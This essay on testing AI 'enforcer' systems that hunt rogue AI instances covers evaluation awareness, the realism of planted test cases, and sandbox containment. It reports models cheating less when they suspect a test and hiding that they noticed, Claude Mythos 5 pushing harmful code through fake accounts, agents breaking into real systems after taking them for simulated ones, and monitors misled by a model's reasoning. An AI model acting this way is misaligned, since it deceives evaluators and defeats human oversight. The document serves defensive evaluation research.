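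Graham Cluley's *Revealed* quotes a joint statement by three antivirus testing laboratories, which found that every product Qihoo submitted had a detection engine from another company, Bitdefender, on by default and Qihoo's own engine off. As far as the laboratories could determine, the versions generally available in Qihoo's main markets had Qihoo's engine on by default and Bitdefender's off. Some of the Bitdefender versions were on supposedly public parts of Qihoo's websites, so testers who downloaded the product themselves could still have received one. Qihoo denied supplying a different version and stopped taking part in the three laboratories' tests, according to South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*.

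The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015) reported that the laboratories had found optimisations in all the recent public versions of Tencent's products, apparently to improve their speed in AV-TEST's performance tests. Ordinary users had the same software as the testers but got little benefit from the optimisations. iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests* reported that the products' performance dropped significantly when testers renamed their tools.

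Testers of AI enforcers can guard against both tricks. Qihoo's versions differed in which engines were switched on, so testers should check that the tested and deployed enforcers have the same instructions, tools and thresholds for acting, as well as the same model. To look for a dependence like Tencent's, they can change details that should not matter, such as file names, and see whether the enforcer's score falls.

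In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory tests from such things as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. During a test, the emissions controls worked fully. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted using the software. The case began with researchers at West Virginia University, who had used portable equipment to measure emissions from ordinary cars on public roads.

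### What language models do when they suspect a test

Telling a model that it is in a benchmark can change its behaviour. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The task was otherwise identical, so a change in difficulty can't explain the difference. But peralice ran this comparison in a single environment and called the results very tentative.

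Fable 5.2 also looked unusually honest on a set of such traps, cheating about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had an exploitable flaw. Outside the traps, it seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) described the same effect within models. Removing their awareness of being evaluated increased their covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. The paper also reported that this awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader would reward. Since reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, an enforcer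 trained on planted cases could pick up similar habits.

Models don't always mention that they have recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions.

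According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of runs in one pre-release test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than expected.

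The 96% figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 can recognise 96% of tests. If the model wondered about tests just as often during real work, the thought would not help distinguish tests from real work. The figure also does not show that the thought changed what the model did.

Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it. In 43% of transcripts, the score meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic said almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

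Without that information, an improvement is hard to interpret. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get a real software developer to accept harmful code and applied pressure through fake accounts. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

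The July incident also shows the reverse error. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often used invalid reasoning to conclude that the people it was attacking were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

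Sometimes the testers mislead the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. An enforcer given the same false information could delete a real instance, along with somebody's unsaved work, because it believed the instance had been planted for a test.

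### Measuring how real a test looks

An enforcer usually has to judge another model's transcript, and models can recognise tests when reading transcripts too. Apollo Research (2025) showed Claude Sonnet 3.7 a transcript of an evaluation and asked it to guess the purpose of the conversation. The model almost always identified the transcript as a test of alignment.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured realism by giving a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, one transcript from a test and one from real use, and asking which was more likely to be the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge gets it wrong. If the two kinds of transcript were indistinguishable, the rate would be about 50%.

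The test transcripts came from Petri, an AI auditor that makes up a situation and plays it out with the model under test. In 50 audits, Petri gave a coding agent a bug to fix without changing the tests, one of which no honest fix could pass. The realism win rate was 4.6% when Petri invented everything and 32.8% when it could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code. In a related set of audits, the judge was much less likely to flag a transcript as "too clean" when Petri had used real material.

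Testers can convert these figures into a rough recognition rate. If the judge recognises a share *q* of the tests and guesses on the rest, it is wrong in (1 − *q*) ÷ 2 of the pairs. A win rate of 4.6% then implies that it recognised 91% of the tests, and 32.8% implies 34%. If an enforcer had these recognition rates, and caught 98% of the plants it recognised and 70% of all other rogue instances, it would score 95% with invented material and 80% with real material. Its catch rate in the field would be 70% either way, so real material would cut the inflation from 25 percentage points to 10.

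This conversion may be too pessimistic, because Sonnet 4.5 knew that each pair contained a test, while an enforcer sees cases one at a time and may never consider whether one is a test. It may also be too optimistic, because newer models could well be better at spotting tests. The real transcripts were few and covered a narrow range. One of the two comparison sets was 25 of Kissane's own coding sessions.

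A model may also be able to recognise a test without acting on it. Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in the realistic audits as in the others. Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in.

Some scenarios look fake whatever the surroundings. In one, a model learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. The win rate for this scenario stayed near zero even with real material. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and then adding real material raised it only to 19.3%. Sonnet 4.5 also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests. This is a problem for enforcers because their most important real cases will be strange and harmful.

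None of these studies measured whether an enforcer recognises tests. They show that models can often spot a test, and that some behave differently when they do, but each model was either under suspicion itself or had been asked to find the test. The studies didn't compare an enforcer's catch rate or wrongful-action rate on cases it took for tests with its rates on cases it took to be real. The headline results from MALT and StepShield don't separate the two kinds of case either.

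*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators working inside AI companies check specific claims about a company's monitors, including that they cover every internal use of AI, would detect a rogue deployment and are trustworthy. Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI.

### Making plants harder to recognise

Realistic material is the countermeasure with the most direct evidence. For innocent controls, testers can use real instances that people have checked, which leaves nothing artificial to notice. For rogues, they can fork a recording of real work, as with matched pairs, but they then have to make everything after the violation consistent. The audits with real code had slightly more contradictions in the tool outputs, probably because a complicated environment is harder to keep track of. Testers must also hide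 from the enforcer any safety label that marks a planted rogue as harmless.

Testers can remove clues that come from timing by scattering the plants at random through ordinary work, unannounced, as TSA does with its bomb images. A batch of 100 suspicious transcripts on a Monday morning looks like a test, however realistic each one is. Among the enforcer's operators, only the few who can call off the test should know about the plants.

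The frequency of rogues is a harder clue to remove. Suppose five in every 10,000 instances are really rogue and testers add 50 planted rogues per 10,000. Ten out of 11 rogues are then plants, so an enforcer that assumed every rogue was a test would be right 91% of the time. If testers added only five per 10,000, the same assumption would be right half the time, but they would need 200,000 instances to test 100 plants. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once could do this fairly quickly. A smaller one might have to wait months for a usable estimate of the catch rate.

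Testers need to replace cases because an enforcer may learn the old ones, either because transcripts end up in a model's training data or because developers keep adjusting the enforcer until it passes. But replacing every case makes scores hard to compare over time. One solution is to make 200 cases together, use a random 100 now and keep the rest secret for a later test. Because the split is random, only chance could make the fresh cases harder. Suppose the enforcer later catches 90 of the used cases and 72 of the fresh ones. The gap of 18 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 29, which is good evidence that the enforcer has learned the used cases. Testers should then retire the used set and rely on the score from the fresh one.

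Replaying a real incident gives testers a violation they didn't have to invent, but the enforcer may still recognise it as a test. A famous incident, such as the attack on Hugging Face, may be in the enforcer's training data, and an old date or software version can reveal that the events are over. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often took its targets to be simulated in the replays, but it had done the same in the original incident, so this doesn't show that the replays looked fake. Like other recordings of natural misbehaviour, replays also leave out any misbehaviour that nobody detected.

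Testers can check whether all this has worked by running a separate classifier to tell planted cases from real ones. The classifier could be another language model, like the judge used by Kissane and colleagues, or a probe that reads a model's internal activity. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that simple probes of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones, and correctly classified current safety evaluations as tests.

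If testers give the classifier planted rogues and ordinary traffic, it can tell them apart just by detecting misbehaviour. They need to compare planted rogues with real rogues, which are scarce, and innocent controls with real innocents. Kissane and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked a judge to pick one test out of many real conversations. The judge seemed to choose the odd one out, for example because the test was much longer than the rest.

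A classifier that does no better than chance is encouraging, but only if it has been tested on enough pairs. If it picks correctly in 50 of 100 pairs, its true accuracy could be as high as 60%, which corresponds to recognising 20% of the plants. With 500 correct in 1,000 pairs, the upper limit is about 53%, which corresponds to recognising 6%. A more capable enforcer might still detect clues that the classifier missed. If the classifier succeeds, that shows the clues exist but not that the enforcer uses them.

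### What if realism never catches up?

Some people doubt that any of these measures will work for long. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the problem gets worse with every generation of models, and Apollo Research could not fully complete its assessment of Opus 4.6 because evaluation awareness made the results too hard to interpret. Apollo Research (2026) also expects more capable models to conceal their awareness better.

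Enforcers may be especially likely to recognise tests, because their job is to notice small inconsistencies in what other agents do and write, and the same sort of inconsistency reveals a planted case. Making an enforcer better at its job may therefore make it better at recognising tests. Testers also have to get every detail right, because a single mistake is enough for the enforcer to notice.

One reply is that it doesn't matter whether an enforcer recognises tests if it behaves the same way regardless. In its document on how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks for this consistency whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. Testers can measure consistency directly by copying the experiment with Fable 5.2, giving an enforcer the same transcripts twice, once with a sentence announcing a test and once without. If it catches 98% of the rogue instances with the sentence and 70% without,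 they have found an inconsistency without having to disguise the test. But if the catch rates are equal, the enforcer might be consistent or might have recognised the test both times.

Testers who have access to the enforcer's internal activity can try to settle this by suppressing its awareness of the test, as in the experiments Hobbhahn described, and seeing whether its behaviour changes. They would have to suppress more than the words expressing that awareness, because when Montoya and colleagues removed those words, the difference in behaviour remained.

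Another reply is to have people review a random sample of the enforcer's real actions, much as researchers tested Volkswagen's cars on the road. The sample includes no planted cases for the enforcer to recognise, so this works well against one that is gentle only when watched. In the earlier example, testers expected 52% of the enforcer's actions to hit a rogue, but reviewers who examined 100 real actions would find only about ten that did. The number of actions would also look wrong, because the enforcer would act about 330 times per 10,000 instances when testers had predicted about 80.

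Reviewers would have much more trouble finding the rogues it missed. The same enforcer leaves about 9,670 instances alone, of which 15 are rogue, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only one or two.

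## How can planted rogues be kept from doing real harm?

A planted rogue realistic enough to fool an enforcer may also be able to do real damage. It could escape the test or attack someone outside it. The enforcer could do harm too, for example by cutting off a bystander's account in response to an exercise. And people who know that tests are under way may mistake a real rogue for a planted one and leave it running.

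### The explosive that flew to Dublin

An airport exercise in Slovakia came close to all of these failures at once. On 2 January 2010, a police officer at Poprad airport hid two pieces of real explosive among passengers' luggage for sniffer dogs to find. The dogs found both, but the officer left a 95-gram package attached to a backpack (*Slovak police mistakenly plant explosive on Poprad-to-Dublin flight*, The Slovak Spectator, 2010). According to the ministry, he was called away to another job and forgot to come back (*Slovakian comedy of errors*, The Irish Times). The backpack's owner, an electrician who worked in Dublin, flew home with the explosive.

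The pilot knew about the package before take-off but flew anyway because the police had planted it. It could not explode without a detonator, so he was probably right to fly. But he was relying on a message, and someone could have used the same message to get a real bomb on board.

The airport sent its warning for Dublin to a baggage-handling company, which said it had arrived by "a second class mail system", according to RTÉ's *Slovakian police apologise over explosives*. Three days after the flight, Irish police raided the passenger's flat and arrested him, and neighbours had to leave their homes. Slovak police had phoned Dublin's airport authority that morning to say he was innocent, but the Irish police said they could not be sure the call was official. They released him that afternoon.

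The explosive was safe without a detonator, but responding to it was still risky because nobody in Dublin had a reliable way to confirm that this was a test. The exercise also put a stranger at risk. Fox News' *Slovak officials admit planting explosives on innocent flier in security test* reported that Irish officials and security experts thought it foolish to hide real bomb parts in innocent passengers' luggage under any circumstances. People testing an AI enforcer can avoid putting strangers at risk by planting rogues only in their own accounts, not in customers' accounts.

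### A letter that did not keep the testers out of jail

In 2019, an Iowa sheriff arrested two Coalfire employees who carried a letter of authorisation listing state employees the police could phone. The first deputies to arrive made some calls and seemed satisfied. Diaz (2026) says in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that six officers told the men they were free to go. Then the sheriff arrived. One contact on the letter didn't answer, and another said he didn't believe the men had permission to break in, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa prosecutors drop charges against men hired to test their security* (2020). The men spent nearly 24 hours in jail. In January 2026, they settled their lawsuit against the county and the sheriff for $600,000.

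Iowa's court administration hired Coalfire and authorised the test, but it did not control the building. County offices shared the courthouse, and the sheriff was responsible for its security. Court officials had told Coalfire in 2015 that they did not control the courthouses, but may not have repeated this for the 2019 contract, according to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's summary of a state senate hearing, *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019). Coalfire drafted that contract, and the courts' lawyers did not review it.

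An outside law firm found no ill intent on either side. It concluded that the biggest problem was a failure to consider the counties (Associated Press, 2019). The chief justice then banned physical break-ins and required that a lawyer review every contract and that sheriffs have a say before testing.

A developer that plants a rogue on rented servers is in much the same position as the court administration, because the cloud provider owns the machines. The provider must therefore agree to the test beforehand.

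### How test environments leaked in 2026

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents under test had reached real outside systems. The UK AI Security Institute had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left a connection open by mistake. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw and then attacked Hugging Face. All three organisations were testing hacking ability rather than enforcers, but a red-team replicator would need a similar environment.

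The institute ran its exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, including the attempt to get harmful code into a public software project. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5's rate of about one run in five is hard to generalise from, because most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort and some later agents reused accounts left by an earlier one. A human maintainer rejected the harmful code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

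The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and did not reconsider soon enough as they improved. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, though agents with correct instructions misbehaved too. The institute also had no dedicated monitor watching the exercise as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July and went unnoticed until 28 July, when general security monitoring picked it up. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

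AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations, and could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic's case was different because its prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found six in which a model had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. A failure that rare can still hurt people. In one run, a model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed and ran within about an hour. In four others, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model attacked the real one. Anthropic had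 reached two of the victims by the time of the report, and neither had noticed anything.

That review also missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, dating from January. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Reading logs afterwards can uncover a leak, but in this case it did so seven months late.

Testers can't count on a planted rogue to recognise when it has reached real systems and stop. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but took a harsher view after a longer investigation (Anthropic, 2026). Mythos 5 had explained away considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. In reruns, making the evidence clearer did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model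 had stopped on its own once it decided its target was real, but when researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually kept attacking.

### Containing the rogue

Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes what the company now asks of outside testers who use pre-release models with reduced safeguards. By default, testers should run hacking tests in a hardened sandbox with no internet access, connected only to the service that runs the model. They should check this setup before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to break out beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds.

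Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions. If the sandbox fails to block internet access, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, but the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and a model that relies on it may treat real computers as simulated. A planted rogue complicates this because its job is to break rules. Its prompt has to separate the fictional rules it may break, such as a pretend company's password policy, from the real ones it must obey, such as staying on the test network. A model trained to go rogue may ignore both kinds, so testers can rely only on the sandbox to contain it.

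Testers should also confirm that the rogue can reach its planted target. Anthropic warns that agents given an impossible task often look for another way to complete it, which may lead them outside the test.

If the rogue gets out anyway, harmless payloads limit the damage. The rogue can steal invented passwords, delete files that have backups, and install a program that only records that somebody ran it. Testers should also check that no company invented for the test shares its name with a real one.

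Testers also need to limit how many copies a replicator can make. If it runs through the developer's servers, as Anthropic recommends for hacking tests, the sandbox never contains the model's weights. Each "copy" is then another session that depends on those servers, and testers can cap the number of sessions or end them all at once. The access keys should stay outside the sandbox, as Anthropic also advises, because a replicator that stole one could start sessions elsewhere.

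A limit on the number of copies can distort the result. Suppose testers start with four replicators that double each round, and allow at most 64. With no enforcer, they reach the limit in round four. If an enforcer removes 40% after each doubling, the population still grows by a fifth per round, and the doubling in round 13 would take it past the limit. From then on, the enforcer cuts 64 copies to about 38, they double, and the limit holds them at 64 again. The outbreak looks stable only because the testers are containing it. Testers should end the run when it reaches the limit and record that the enforcer failed to contain the outbreak.

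Testers need a way to stop the rogue without its cooperation. Anthropic built a classifier that detects escape attempts or unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A simpler rule, such as ending any run that contacts an address outside an approved list, catches less but involves no judgment that the rogue could influence by arguing.

Anthropic ran some of its newer after-the-fact monitors on the records of the incidents. These monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to classify the setting as simulated and the behaviour as harming nobody. The live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

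### Who should know that it is a test?

The Dublin passenger needed a label on the package that the police would believe. But an enforcer that can read a planted rogue's label can tell that it is being tested. A label that rogues can copy is worse, because real rogues can use it to escape attention.

The enforcer itself doesn't need the label. The people and systems that respond to it do. Testers can therefore keep a sealed register, a list of planted instances that neither the enforcer nor any instance can read or change, and put a gate between the enforcer and the outside world. The gate would work like this:

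1. The enforcer decides what to do about an instance without knowing whether it is planted.
2. If the action affects only the test network, the gate lets it through. A planted instance is disposable, so the enforcer can really delete it and will see the result it expects.
3. If the action would reach an outsider, such as a request that a cloud provider freeze an account, the gate checks the register.
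4. For a planted instance, the gate records the request and returns an imitation of the usual reply. For any other instance, it forwards the request.

The gate should take equally long for plants and real rogues, or the enforcer could learn to recognise plants by the delay. The delay must also be short. If a real replicator doubles every hour, a ten-second automatic check lets it grow by about 0.2%, but waiting an hour for somebody to return a phone call lets it double.

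Each entry in the register should name one running copy and state where it may run and when the test ends. The gate then treats a copy that turns up outside the test network as a real rogue. If an entry covered all of a replicator's descendants wherever they went, an escaped copy would still count as part of the test. The gate should never accept an instance's own claim to be part of a test.

Testers can also prove that they didn't change the register after seeing the results. Before the test, they run the register and a long random number through a hash function and give the resulting short code to an outside party. Anyone who later receives the register and the number can recompute the code, which won't match if somebody has changed even one label. The random number prevents an enforcer that sees the code from working out the register by trial and error.

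Even a well-kept register can't guarantee that the enforcer stays ignorant. In April 2026, AISI described a sandboxed agent that identified the institute by name despite countermeasures, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

The gate can also fail, so a named person has to be able to halt the enforcer. The Iowa letter shows how this can go wrong when one contact is asleep and another disagrees about what the test allows. Testers should have at least two people on call who have read the same plan, and should try phoning them before the test. Those people need direct control over the enforcer's permissions, since a faulty enforcer may not stop when asked. Turning it off would leave real rogues unopposed, so they should first limit it to flagging suspects for humans to handle. A rogue could also fake a stand-down call,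 so outsiders need a way to verify one, such as calling back on a number agreed beforehand.

A second approach is delayed disclosure, where responders learn about the test only after they have responded. There is no label to leak or forge, and no one can dismiss a real rogue as an exercise. But the responders carry out their full response. Iowa's State Patrol learned of a test at the state's Judicial Branch Building several days after it ended. The testers had set off no alarm, but a lieutenant told the senate hearing that an officer would have responded to one immediately, with a potential risk of harm. For AI enforcers, delayed disclosure is reasonable if everything the enforcer can affect belongs to the testers and all its actions are reversible.

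The third approach is to simulate everything, including the network, the bystanders and the cloud provider. Nothing in the test can then reach outsiders, provided the simulation is disconnected from the outside world. Anthropic wrongly believed that its own simulation was. But the enforcer may notice that its surroundings are fake, and testers don't learn whether its commands would work on the live system.

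| Approach | Who knows during the test | How a real rogue might benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed register | A few people and the gate | It forges an entry, or somebody wrongly assumes it has one | Building and guarding the register and gate |
| Delayed disclosure | Only the testers | It strikes while responders are busy with the exercise | A full response to a false emergency |
| Full simulation | Everyone, and possibly the enforcer | It reaches the real network while staff assume that everything is simulated | Less realism, and no test of the live system |

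A sealed register is probably the best choice for live tests, because it is the only one of these approaches that can protect outsiders while leaving the enforcer in its normal surroundings. It is also the hardest to build. Testers who can't yet keep a secret from their enforcer would do better to start with a simulation and admit that the enforcer may know it is being tested.

### When is a simulated replicator enough?

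A simulated replicator has no weights to copy. Each time it "replicates", the test software adds another machine to the list of infected ones and writes the log entries that a real copy would produce.

Researchers have used simulations to study dangerous attackers without endangering anyone. After its own incident, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about what they would do on a real network.

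This uncertainty matters less in a test of an enforcer. Testers want the replicator to misbehave, so it makes little difference whether it believes its victims are real, but the enforcer's beliefs could spoil the result.

A simulated replicator is therefore enough to test whether an enforcer removes copies faster than they appear, whether it finds the last one, and how many innocent instances it targets. Testers can set any doubling time, including ones too short for any current AI to achieve. They can also repeat the outbreak hundreds of times, which would be reckless with a real replicator.

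To check that the enforcer's commands work on real machines, testers can use an ordinary program that starts a limited number of copies of itself on computers they own. They also need to test how the enforcer copes with an opponent that changes its plans, which a script can't show. That test requires a live language model, but the model can still run on the developer's servers, with its actions confined to the sandbox.

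A replicator that carries its own weights is the hardest planted rogue to justify, because it could keep running after the developer cut it off. Testers might want one to check whether the enforcer notices a model's weights moving across the network, but they could send a file of random numbers of the same size instead. The file would generate much the same traffic, and nobody could run it if it escaped.
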